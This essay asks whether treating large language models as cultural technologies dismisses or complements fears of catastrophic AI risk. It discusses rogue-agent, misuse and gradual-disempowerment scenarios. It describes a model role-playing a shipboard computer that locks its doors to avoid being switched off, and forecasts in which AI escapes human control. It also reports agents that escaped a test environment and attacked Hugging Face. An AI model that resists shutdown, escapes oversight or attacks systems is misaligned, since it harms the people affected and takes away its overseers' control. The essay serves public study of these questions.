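# Does Seeing AI Models as Cultural Technologies Complement or Dismiss Concerns about Catastrophic Risk?

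## What it means to call a language model a cultural technology

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build them by fitting a statistical model to an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They can answer questions, draft letters, translate and write software. Much of the public argument about them is over whether they are, or will soon become, intelligent agents with aims of their own. Some researchers fear that such agents could kill vast numbers of people or permanently take control away from humanity.

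Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thinks this argument starts from the wrong premise. She, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans see large models as cultural and social technologies, not primarily as intelligent agents. They group the models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which people use to pass on what they know and to coordinate with strangers.

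In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) argues that if a chatbot is more like a library catalogue than a person, no one should fear that it will act on its own. He finds the fear of uncontrollable artificial intelligence about as sensible as nightmares about "card catalogs going feral". Whether this joke is also an argument depends on how much of a present-day model resembles a catalogue.

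### Cultural and social technologies

Shalizi points out that every technology is cultural in one sense, because people learn it from other people. Whatever passes from one mind to another has to take some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. He reserves the term "cultural technology" for technologies that change how people pass things on, as writing, print and sound recording did.

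Whether something is a cultural technology depends on what kind of technology it is, not on how large its effects are. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) use steam and electricity to mark the boundary. The steam engine changed culture a great deal, but it isn't a cultural technology. They allow that a cultural technology such as Wikipedia may change little, while 18th-century print played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. Calling a model a cultural technology therefore doesn't imply that it is minor, and Farrell and colleagues think the label should raise people's estimate of what it might do.

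A social technology is an arrangement that coordinates many people by simplifying information about them. The standard example is the market price, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described as a summary of knowledge that no single person could hold. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, explains it with car batteries. A battery maker needs to know what lithium costs but not how it is mined, and a car maker needs to know only the price of the battery. Governments use census categories in a similar way. Officials sort households into a few groups so that they can tax and plan for millions of people they will never meet.

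Summaries of this kind leave out most of the detail, and nobody can recover it from the summary. For example, you can't work out the state of a mine from the price of lithium. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a "coarse-graining", a term from complexity science for a summary that keeps some features of a complicated thing and discards the rest.

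Discarding information can cost somebody money. Their example is the grain trade of 19th-century Chicago, where merchants needed standard grades to buy grain without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers by grade, then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain for the blend to qualify for a higher-priced grade. The farmers felt that someone was stealing from them, but they had difficulty explaining how a scheme that looked merely technical amounted to theft.

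Large models, on this account, belong to both families. They give people access to what others have written, as a catalogue or a search engine does, and they rework it into new forms, as a market or a bureaucracy does. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. Through the machine, that person is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Researchers with access to both the model and its training text can estimate which documents most influenced a given output. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) illustrates this with a match to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

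### From a body of text to an answer

Shalizi says his account of the mechanism doesn't depend on neural networks, which he suspects may simply be the first method that worked.

It begins with the text. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model gives a probability to any sequence of tokens by multiplying together the probability of each token given all those before it:

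P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In pretraining, an algorithm fits this model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the text that people wrote as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

Suppose the training text contains a thousand letters beginning "Dear Hiring", of which 900 continue with "Manager", 80 with "Team" and 20 with "Committee". The algorithm scores a model by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the words that came next. A model that assigns 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 scores about −375. One that assigns 0.98 to "Manager" and 0.01 to each of the others scores lower, about −479, because it gave a probability of only 0.01 to the word that came next in a hundred of the letters. No assignment scores better than the true frequencies. This is what Shalizi means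 when he writes that the fitting process strives, by design, to reproduce the distribution of the text.

When somebody types a prompt, the model treats it as the beginning of a sequence and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities (so it picks "Manager" about nine times in ten), adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. In statistical terms, the prompt conditions the model and the answer is a sample.

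A plain table of counts would fail almost immediately, because most prompts of any length are new. Presumably, few people have written a cover letter as a lighthouse keeper who wants to retrain as a dentist. The model handles new prompts by smoothing, which means treating contexts that look different as similar and pooling what they have in common. When it writes the lighthouse keeper's letter, it draws on letters by other people changing careers.

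Smoothing also determines which differences the model ignores, which is one source of its lossiness. The drawback of smoothing, as Farrell and Shalizi explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is that a model fitted to do well on average does worse in rare situations, and there may be no sign that it has entered one.

A system that has only been pretrained seems fairly described as a catalogue that people can query in plain language and that composes an entry when none exists. Today's products are also trained with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. This pushes the model towards results that somebody wants, whether or not they were common in the original text. Agentic deployment puts a model in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that its outputs become actions. For example, people handed their email, calendars and files to OpenClaw,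 a system discussed in RealClearBooks' *AI's Blank Space* (2026).

Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that reinforcement learning, to some extent, trains a model toward a different distribution from that of the training text. He treats this mostly as an opportunity for artists and engineers. Much of the dispute over catastrophic risk is about whether this difference is more than an opportunity.

### How the framing took shape

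Shalizi calls the view "Gopnikism", a word he thinks he coined in late 2022 or early 2023. Gopnik and two Berkeley colleagues, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, gave the view its first full academic statement in *Imitation versus Innovation*, which they circulated as a preprint in May 2023 and published in a journal that October.

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes between two things minds do, transmission and truth-seeking. Transmission is passing on an idea faithfully, whether or not it is true. Children are so good at this that they will copy even the steps of a demonstration that plainly do nothing. Truth-seeking is perceiving the world, acting on it, and changing one's beliefs when the results are surprising. Cultures need both, since somebody has to discover a thing before others can copy it.

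Yiu and colleagues argue that language models are extraordinarily powerful tools for transmitting information, but that no part of their training is aimed at seeking truth. They say it is wrong to treat the models as individual agents, though they also say their work does not aim to decide whether the models are intelligent agents. They add that other AI systems, including some that learn by reinforcement, may come closer to truth-seeking, though in their own tests such systems were still very limited compared with children.

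The framing's comparison of language models to social institutions appeared in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi 2023), an essay published in *The Economist* in June 2023. Researchers had been sharing a cartoon of a language model as a shoggoth, one of H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless monsters, holding up a smiling mask. Lovecraft's shoggoths were servants that rebelled against their makers, so the joke was also a warning. The essay accepts the comparison but argues that people have lived with shoggoths since the industrial revolution, in the form of the market, bureaucracy and electoral democracy. A companion post, Shalizi's *On Shoggothim* (2023), already compares language models to library catalogues. It also notes that markets and states, unlike language models, not only take in the products of human minds but also run on human beings.

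The March 2025 article in *Science*, which has four authors, combined the cultural and social sides of the idea. Shalizi sharpened the cultural side in his March 2026 slides, where he describes generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis, and as "mechanized/prosthetic tradition", on the grounds that most human culture is also formulaic and no worse for it. In their May 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi develop the social side, mainly through bureaucracy. They also make their bluntest statement about agency there, calling it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

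Many people call language models cultural technologies without sharing Gopnik's account of them. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, describes three other schools, including the interactionists and the structuralists. Interactionists, who follow the anthropologist Dan Sperber, are mainly interested in how people interpret the models' output. Human minds readily detect agents where there are none, such as in clouds and the wind, so interactionists ask what people will make of fluent text with nobody behind it. Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby hold that language is a system whose main properties don't depend on the world or on what speakers intend, so Gopnik's contrast between passing on culture and discovering facts matters little to them.

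Farrell calls the school that matters most for questions of risk "role play", after work by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. They compare a model to a player of Twenty Questions who doesn't pick an object at the start. Many objects remain possible, each answer rules some of them out, and the model settles on one only at the end. It treats characters in the same way. The training text contains a huge number of characters, and a conversation narrows them down to one, such as a helpful assistant or a rejected lover. One of these characters is the rogue AI of science fiction, which attacks humans to protect itself, and a suitable prompt will lead the model to play it.

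Shanahan and his colleagues deny that this reveals any hidden self with an agenda. But as Farrell notes, their approach ties the cultural side of the models to the agentic side much more closely than the other schools do. (He later added a fifth approach, humanism, in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*; its adherents oppose the models for replacing human culture with something alien.)

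### What would count as an agent

Farrell and colleagues judge agency by what humans and other animals can do. An agent perceives a changing world and acts on it. It builds new models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in, and forms new goals. By this standard, they argue, large models are not agents, and scaling up the same designs with more data and computing power will not make them agents. Shalizi goes further, arguing that they lack even the sort of goal a thermostat has.

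They see no reason in principle, though, why an artificial system could not meet the standard one day, given that brains do, and they mention robotics as a field where people are trying. They claim that such systems are still very far from human capacities, and that large models are a different kind of thing.

The framing's standard for an agent is demanding, and it isn't obvious that a system must meet it to be dangerous. A computer worm forms no new goals and has no theory of the world to revise, yet it can spread well beyond what its author wanted. Software companies also usually use "agent" in a weaker sense, to mean a system that takes a task, chooses steps towards it and adjusts to the results. A model could be an agent in this sense without meeting the framing's standard.

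### Three routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whatever the cause. At least three scenarios could lead to such harm.

In the rogue-agent story, AI systems act against what their developers or users intend. This is the fear behind the cartoon shoggoth and the writer Vernor Vinge's 1990s essays on the "Singularity", a moment when machines would surpass human intelligence and perhaps displace humanity.

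In misuse scenarios, the model does what someone asks, and the danger comes from the person asking. Farrell mentions in passing that companies already use reinforcement learning to make models less likely to give instructions for making bombs. In the catastrophic version, the instructions would be for making a pathogen.

In the institutional story, governments and firms gradually hand over their judgement to their AI systems, come to see the world only through the summaries those systems produce, and lose the ability to notice or correct mistakes. The story involves no malicious actor and does not require a disobedient machine. Something similar happened without computers in Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi recount this in the Knight First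 Amendment Institute essay as a precedent for the blind spots that language models might create if officials come to rely on them.

### The classification, the denial of agency and the distraction charge

People who call language models a cultural technology tend to make three claims together. The first, the classification, is that large models belong to the class of cultural and social technologies. The second, the denial of agency, is that they are not agents and that scaling will not make them agents. The third, the distraction charge, is that talk of superintelligent agents draws attention away from real problems. Someone could fully accept the classification and reject the other two claims.

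No definition of "cultural technology" or "agent" rules out being both, so classifying a language model as a cultural technology does not imply that it lacks agency. The classification describes what a model learned from and how it affects the passing on of knowledge, which leaves open what else a developer can build out of it. Farrell and colleagues write that large models should not be viewed "primarily" as agents, which leaves room for both descriptions. They also make the stronger claim that the models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, for the separate reason that the models have no conception of truth and falsity.

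Farrell compares machine learning to markets and bureaucracies, writing that none of these systems can make choices on its own behalf, and that machine learning will not rise up against us any more, or any less, than markets and bureaucracies already have. But the comparison is limited, because one reason a bureaucracy cannot outlive or dispense with its people is that it consists of them, and a machine learning system does not.

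A reader called Seth made this objection in 2023 in a comment on *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log about the *Economist* essay. He wrote that people who fear AI imagine something that would exist independently of humanity, which no market or state could do. Another reader replied that the essay addresses this idea and calls it nonsense. Even if it does, calling an idea nonsense doesn't refute it, and grouping models with things that all need people to operate doesn't show that models need people too.

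Role play widens the gap. If human writing includes characters like the machine that turns on its makers, a model may produce that machine's lines because it is a cultural technology. Those lines are only text in a chat window, but some could be executed as commands when the model is deployed as an agent.

Classifying language models as cultural technologies gives some support to the claim that they aren't agents. If a model of human text would talk like a person whether or not it had a mind, its talk is poor evidence that it has one. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit, characters whom listeners enjoy without believing that they exist. The classification therefore removes one bad reason for believing in machine agency, but it doesn't rule out good ones. It also isn't enough to support the forecast about scaling, which needs separate premises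 about what different kinds of training can produce.

Even if language models lack agency, that bears on only one of the routes to catastrophe. A very good index to dangerous knowledge would be enough for someone planning a massacre, even if it had no goals, and under this framing these models are very good indexes. The institutional route fits the framing better still, since the framing is mainly about lossy summaries and the people they fail. A person could fully accept the comparison to card catalogues and still consider mass death one of the most serious things to worry about.

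The charge that worry about machine rebellion distracts from other problems is a claim about people rather than machines. Farrell and colleagues give it more weight than their complaint that models are wrongly described as agents. Yet its truth doesn't depend on whether models are agents. The worry could lead the public to neglect other problems even if models were agents, and it could have brought money and legislators to those problems even if models were only catalogues. Evidence about where reporters, funders and governments spend their time might show whether the charge is true.

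## The view that rogue-agent fears mistake what models are

If large models are not agents, no model can turn on its makers, and people who fear this are worrying about the wrong thing. Gopnik explains the mistake with two old stories. In one, the rabbi of Prague brings a clay man, the golem, to life to defend the community, and the golem goes mad. In the other, visitors tell villagers they can make soup from stones, though it would be even better with an onion, some barley and perhaps a chicken.

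In *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, a 2025 interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, Gopnik says that a lot of people, including people in the AI industry, picture AI as a golem when they should picture it as stone soup. In her analogy, the stones are a few algorithms, and the villagers' food is the text and pictures people put on the internet, the ratings given by poorly paid workers in Kenya, and the effort users put into their prompts. The soup is richer than anything one villager could have cooked, but unlike the golem, it has not been brought to life.

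Gopnik and her co-authors give four reasons to believe that models lack goals, apart from the story about soup, which isn't evidence for that claim. Two are about how the models work, and two are about the people who fear them.

### Text about an agent

Shalizi gives the most exact version of the argument from how models work. In steps, it runs like this:

1. A large model samples from a distribution of text, and a prompt only conditions that distribution.
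2. Prompting a model to "be an agent" therefore produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.
3. Producing such text is not the same as having beliefs, desires and intentions.
4. So the model is not an agent, whatever the prompt.

A model told that it is a ship's computer and that the crew will switch it off at midnight may well write that it is locking the doors. If the prompt says instead that the computer is looking forward to its retirement, the same model will write a farewell speech. This makes the view appealing, because anything that really wanted to survive would presumably still want to after the prompt changed.

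Shalizi also denies that the models reason or plan. Half in jest, he allows them one goal. A language model is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state (here, the most recent stretch of text). If such a chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't run in fixed cycles, its long-run frequencies settle on a single distribution π, which satisfies

π = πP

where P is the table of probabilities for moving from each state to the next. Wherever the prompt starts the model off, each new token brings it, on average, a little closer to π. So its goal, if it has one, is to forget the prompt and sample from π forever. As Shalizi remarks, this isn't what people have in mind.

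His comparison with card catalogues belongs with this argument. Both put an inquirer in touch with the work of other minds, but a card catalogue is safe because it does nothing until a reader pulls out a card, and any action after that is the reader's. A chatbot that answers questions is much like this. When a program runs the model's output as commands, no reader decides whether to act on it, so the comparison is no longer reassuring.

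Another problem with inferring "it isn't an agent" from "it samples text" is that the same notation fits agents. If *h* is everything that has happened to a fox so far and *a* is what it does next, the fox's behaviour is a conditional distribution, P(*a* | *h*). Researchers who train programs to play games call such a distribution a policy, including for programs that plainly play to win. So sampling from a conditional distribution doesn't count against being an agent. The particular distribution matters, and pretraining is only the first thing that shapes it.

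Farrell and Shalizi give a partial answer in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they write that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers". Software optimises a model's parameters during training, but that doesn't make the finished model an optimiser. They also cite evidence that models become less coherent as they reason for longer. The distinction between the training process and the finished model is a good one, but it doesn't settle whether the model is an optimiser, because an optimising process can produce things that pursue goals as well as things that don't. Natural selection produced both the fox, which hunts rabbits, and the fox's fur.

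### A closer copy

Someone might accept all this about today's models and still expect bigger ones to be different. Farrell and colleagues reply that scaling "won't change this". They don't spell out the steps, but the reasoning seems to be:

1. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it matches text.
2. More data and computing power improve the match.
3. A better match to text doesn't supply what an agent needs, such as the ability to form new goals.
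4. So scaling will not turn large models into agents.

Statistics can make this more precise than the *Science* article does. Let *p* be the distribution of human text and *q* the model's. The average loss in pretraining (the score from the "Dear Hiring" example with its sign reversed) splits into two parts:

average loss = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*)

H(*p*), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. D(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the extra loss from the mismatch between *q* and *p*, and it is zero only when the two are equal. With the thousand letters, about 375 points of loss came from the letters themselves, and the mismatch added another 104 for the cruder model. Scaling can shrink only the mismatch. A model with unlimited data and computing power would reach *q* = *p*, where its loss could fall no further, and the score would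 never have rewarded it for wanting anything.

In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) objected that this picture leaves out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He told Gopnik that these models could already prove some theorems, and that people who build them had told him further scaling kept improving them at it. She replied that they work the same way as all other models. The web contains many worked solutions, so a model can pick up the pattern of the steps and reproduce it on another problem. In terms of the formula, worked solutions are part of *p*, and a model that reasons better has only moved closer to *p*.

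Cowen wasn't satisfied, and said the model mostly beats humans when he makes up an economics problem that nobody has seen before. Gopnik asked whether it would come up with a new insight about economics or only use the apparatus economists already have. She added, "we don't know. We'll actually see what happens."

Her caution seems right, because the formula is less reassuring than it looks. The text comes from people, who are agents. When a burglar writes down his plan, each line serves an aim, and a perfect copy of *p* would continue the plan about as competently as he would. Whether the copy has the aim or merely continues it is philosophically interesting, but it would matter much less to the householder if the lines the copy wrote were also being carried out.

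The formula also covers only pretraining. Gopnik told Cowen that the objective of reasoning models is to produce the sort of thing that a human will like, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. She may well be right, but that objective is different from matching text. Once developers reward something else, improvement no longer stops at *p*, and we can't infer where these models will end up from a claim about scaling pretraining.

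### Agents where there are none

If nothing in the mechanism suggests an agent, somebody has to explain why so many clever people think they see one. Farrell and colleagues offer an explanation from psychology:

1. People find large cultural and social technologies hard to think about, so they picture them as agents.
2. Large models are technologies of this kind, and they talk.
3. So people would take large models for agents even if they were not.
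4. So the impression that they are agents deserves little weight.

People treat many systems and texts as if they were agents. They talk about what the market wants, and the law treats companies as a kind of person. Farrell and Shalizi add nations and bureaucracies, which people have often credited with friendly or hostile intentions they didn't have. Gopnik cites Socrates, who objected to writing partly because readers would treat a book as a person even though they couldn't have a dialogue with it. People find this harder to avoid with a chatbot, because it answers them.

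This is a good argument against relying on impressions, but it can't show that the impressions are wrong. If people would report an agent 95 times in 100 when there is one and 90 times in 100 when there isn't, their reports are nearly worthless as evidence. Even so, someone who began with a 10% belief that a model was an agent should raise it to about 10.5% on hearing such a report, not lower it. People see faces both in clouds and on other people, so finding out whether models are agents would require looking at the models themselves.

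Gopnik also rejects a narrower claim than she first appears to. In her essay *Stone Soup AI*, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), she rejects the idea that models are "individual intelligent agents, analogous to human agents", but an agent needn't be analogous to a human one. Her own example, in the conversation with Cowen, is a kitten, which she calls a genuinely intelligent agent that probably won't change the world much, whereas print changed it radically. The example is a good answer to people who think that agency alone makes a thing powerful. But people who fear rogue agents are worried about a system that has both its own aims, as a kitten does, and print's power to change the world.

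The comparison with markets also raises a problem for this view. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi writes that markets and bureaucracies have "an implacable drive" to expand and to draw more of the world into themselves. He settles on "drive" because he finds "agenda" and "purpose" too anthropomorphic, and he thinks these systems aren't intelligent in the way people are. If he is right, a system without beliefs or desires can still put steady pressure on people, so showing that a model has neither isn't enough to show that it will stay under human control.

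### The argument from myth

The other argument about the people who are afraid concerns where they got the idea:

1. Stories of artificial beings that turn on their makers are far older than language models.
2. Present fears repeat those stories, which reached the AI industry by way of science fiction.
3. So the fears did not come from studying the models.
4. So there is no good reason to hold them.

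Farrell traces these fears back to Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 predicted superhuman machine intelligence within thirty years and wrote that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. OpenAI's founders said they chose a non-profit structure because commercial incentives might lead developers to risk human extinction. Farrell sees the same influence in *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI systems speed up AI research until they can escape human control. He grants that it mentions neither the Singularity nor the shoggoth, but he thinks its arguments are built on both.

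Shalizi suspects that the name "artificial intelligence" encouraged myths about AI systems. He thinks there would be far fewer if "complex information processing", the duller name that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred in 1956, had stuck. Their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, first ran on people because the computer was on back order. One evening in January 1956, Simon gave index cards to his wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person acted as one subroutine or one piece of memory, and together they proved theorems.

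He also notices a mathematical mistake that otherwise competent people make on this subject. They wrongly infer that a quantity that keeps increasing must go to infinity, or even get there by a particular date. The function 1 − e^(−t) rises forever and never reaches 1. Ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = x, has no upper limit, but it is finite at every finite time. A quantity has to grow faster than that to become infinite by a given date. For example, dx/dt = x² starting from x = 1 at t = 0 gives x = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. This is a fair criticism of the more excitable writing about the Singularity. It is a weaker objection to the fear of losing control, because a machine wouldn't need infinite intelligence to escape human control. Intelligence that levelled off somewhat above the human level might be enough.

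People outside the group also make the argument from myth. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, after AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models. Kaplan called the existential danger from AI "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction. He wouldn't rule it out, but he compared it to the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. He has also argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already be here, so people can make the argument from myth without thinking of models as library catalogues.

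Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also calls the takeover scenario "a persistent trope of science fiction". It argues that replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" makes the claim much more plausible. That may be right, but one technology could do both, and the article accepts that someone could use AI to design a deadly and highly contagious virus.

The last step is weak because where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. The physicist Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and atomic bombs turned out to be possible. An argument about origins has some force when people would hold the belief whatever the facts were, and when they have no other support for it. It can justify asking them for better reasons, but critics still have to examine the reasons they give.

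The history is also more mixed than "science fiction" suggests, because some of the people who first had the idea knew a great deal about computing. According to the essay *Is This the Singularity?*, Vinge took the word "singularity" from a remark by John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who thought that technology was carrying humanity towards "some essential singularity". He took the mechanism from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote that a superhuman machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces public warnings of this kind back to at least 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking raised the concern alongside leading AI researchers such as Max Tegmark. This history doesn't show that the fear is correct, and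 Farrell and Shalizi are right that the idea is older than the technology, since Good and von Neumann couldn't have studied language models.

Good's reasoning can be judged without knowing who passed it on. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Farrell quotes a reply from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie mostly outside the design, so better designs won't remove them. This reply addresses the argument itself, and evidence could support it or count against it. It also leads to a more conditional view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his sceptical account of AI's effects holds "unless and until"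 there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves, and that people should take this possibility seriously.

### How far each of the authors goes

Shalizi and his three co-authors on the *Science* article do not all hold the view equally strongly. Shalizi goes furthest, and he asks readers not to blame the others for what he writes on his own. In the article, which is milder, all four allow that people can debate how much to worry now about future systems with the abilities of agents, and how to handle them if they appear. They reject treating large models as those systems. On this reading, the framing leaves rogue-agent risk open as a question about some other technology.

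A year later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi sound less patient. They call it "a scandal" that a dream from the 1990s still shapes the debate, and they want to move discussion away from whether AI will transform the human condition. They write that everything they say about institutions may stop mattering "when the bots come marching in", but they call that a pious or blasphemous hope, not a rational forecast. They also say they aren't trying to predict the future. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that seeing large models as agents in the making is a category error, since whether the models are agents in the making depends on what happens to them next.

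Gopnik uses nearly the same phrase and then qualifies it. She told Eagleman that it is a "category mistake" to think of a large model as an intelligent agent, but also that AI might develop intelligent agents at some point. She expects this to be much harder and thinks it is much further off. In her conversation with Cowen, she gave no number for the risk of extinction, but said she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and found out something about the world that nobody around it knew. Cowen replied that AI already does this in biology. At a talk in Los Angeles, which Alene Dawson reported for the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik said she would think again about a system that explored the external world on its own and changed its mind because of what it found, as a two-year-old does.

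A system could pass these tests, so evidence could count against Gopnik's denial of agency, as it couldn't if her claim were purely about categories. But the tests measure curiosity, and a system with no curiosity about how the world works could still pursue a task in ways its developers had forbidden.

Gopnik's most recent statement of the view, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), adds a digital child to the golem and the soup to explain what AI still can't do. It appeared on 15 July, one day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which OpenAI later traced to its own agents. The attack bears on her view, but she doesn't appear to have responded to it publicly. Farrell and Shalizi's essay, from May, also predates the disclosure.

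Several people who heard Gopnik speak in Los Angeles told Dawson that Gopnik might be underestimating the risks of AI systems that influence life-and-death decisions. Gopnik answered that she didn't mean to minimise the stakes, since cultural technologies have destabilised societies before, but said the golem story distracts people from "the real worries". She wants legislation, and pointed out that anyone who opens a hot-dog stand has to go through all sorts of regulations.

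## The view that the framing adds neglected harms, some of them catastrophic

Gopnik's answer in Los Angeles suggests that if large models are like print and bureaucracy, people may have more to fear from them than they think, because print and bureaucracy changed the world and sometimes made parts of it much worse. Farrell and colleagues write that thinking of the models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact". They add that nobody yet knows whether large models will matter as much as print, markets or bureaucracies did.

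Proponents of the framing list mostly familiar harms. Because models are most accurate about what is common in their training text, they may make culture more uniform. The companies that own the models may profit at the expense of the people whose writing the models are trained on, and office workers may lose their jobs, as typists and human "computers" once did. These harms are serious, but they fall well short of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Connecting the framing to catastrophe requires showing that a technology with no intentions can do harm on that scale.

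### From a summary to a famine

Farrell writes in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that markets and states are incapable of caring if they crush the powerless. The deadliest example from those who proposed the framing is the famine in Maoist China, when the state took grain based on exaggerated harvest figures and left people to starve.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a province grows 100 tonnes of grain, its people need 65 tonnes to get through the year, and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. If officials report the harvest accurately, the state takes 30 tonnes and leaves 70, which is enough. If they report 150 tonnes, the state takes 45. Its records then show 105 tonnes left in the province, but only 55 remain, and people go hungry.

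More generally, if the true harvest is *H*, the officials exaggerate it by a factor *r*, and the state takes a share *s* of what they report, then

grain left in the province = *H*(1 − *sr*)

grain left according to the ledger = *rH*(1 − *s*)

As *r* rises, the first quantity falls and the second rises. A planner in the capital who reads only the ledger therefore sees the province doing better as it gets hungrier, and has no reason to stop.

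This can happen without anyone wanting a famine, as long as officials prefer praise to blame. False statistics were only one cause of the starvation in China. Officials also seized the grain, and the leadership had made it dangerous to report bad news. The false figures made the policy seem to be succeeding, which allowed it to go on killing people.

The financial crisis of 2008 suggests that summaries can contribute to harm even when they are accurate. Central banks followed the economy through a few key variables, such as inflation. Farrell and colleagues argue that this brought apparent stability while instability built up in the housing market, to which central banks paid little attention. An accurate inflation figure doesn't show whether people can repay their mortgages. The crisis ruined a lot of people, but it wasn't a catastrophe in the sense used here, and it had other causes too.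 It is better evidence that relying on such summaries can do harm than that doing so can kill millions.

In both cases, an institution too big to look at everything acted on a summary, and a problem the summary hid got worse. People who could see the problem kept quiet or went unheard until the damage was too large to miss.

### Could AI-written summaries do the same?

Suppose a ministry stops reading reports from its provinces and reads a language model's summaries instead. This would have the same result as the harvest figures only if several things were true.

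Officials would have to act on the summaries in life-and-death matters without checking them against anything else. This is easy to imagine in a food ministry or an army. The US Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering already wants Pentagon employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

The errors would also have to point the same way. Suppose *n* officials each estimate a harvest, each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two of the errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

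σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging the reports of a hundred officials reduces the variance to a hundredth of a single official's. If ρ is 0.5, the variance never falls below half, however many officials there are. A bias that they all share, like the exaggeration in the harvest reports, doesn't average out. A hundred offices that use one model may share a bias in this way, since the model is likely to leave out the same sort of thing in each.

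The model would also have to miss the early signs. A clerk who meets a case that doesn't fit the rules may start to doubt the rules, whereas a model may put the case in the nearest familiar category. Models that summarise letters from the public are good at finding common complaints but bad at finding the one letter that reports something new, which in a famine might come from the first village to run out of food.

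Finally, the other ways for news to reach leaders would have to fail, which depends more on the government than on the model. Some officials in China have forcibly discouraged people from taking complaints to the central authorities, and officials whose careers depended on a model's summaries would presumably learn to write reports that the model would summarise favourably. But a model could also help by reading thousands of complaints that no ministry has the staff to read.

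It isn't clear that all of these conditions hold anywhere today. A government that kept its inspectors and let people complain would probably notice a famine even if its software showed no sign of one. The danger is greatest under governments that already punish people for reporting bad news, and these governments may be especially keen on a source of information that never contradicts them.

### Losing control slowly

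Even the most cruel governments have needed people to grow food, pay taxes and fight. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if governments no longer needed people for these things.

They argue that two things keep the economy, the state and culture roughly in line with human wishes. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy things. The other is that these systems need human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. If AI did the work, the second influence would disappear. The first would weaken too, since people without jobs can't achieve much by striking.

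In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most production therefore serves people who earn their money by working. If the money went to AI systems and their owners, production would serve them instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare the state in such a future to today's "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenues, need little tax from their citizens and tend to give them less attention. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a set of beliefs that ruins its holders tends to die out with them. Beliefs that AI systems could keep spreading wouldn't have this limit.

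Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on these systems to check one another. If companies stop paying wages, the government can tax them and give everybody an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Influence between the systems, they add, can do harm as easily as good, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape public policy and attitudes.

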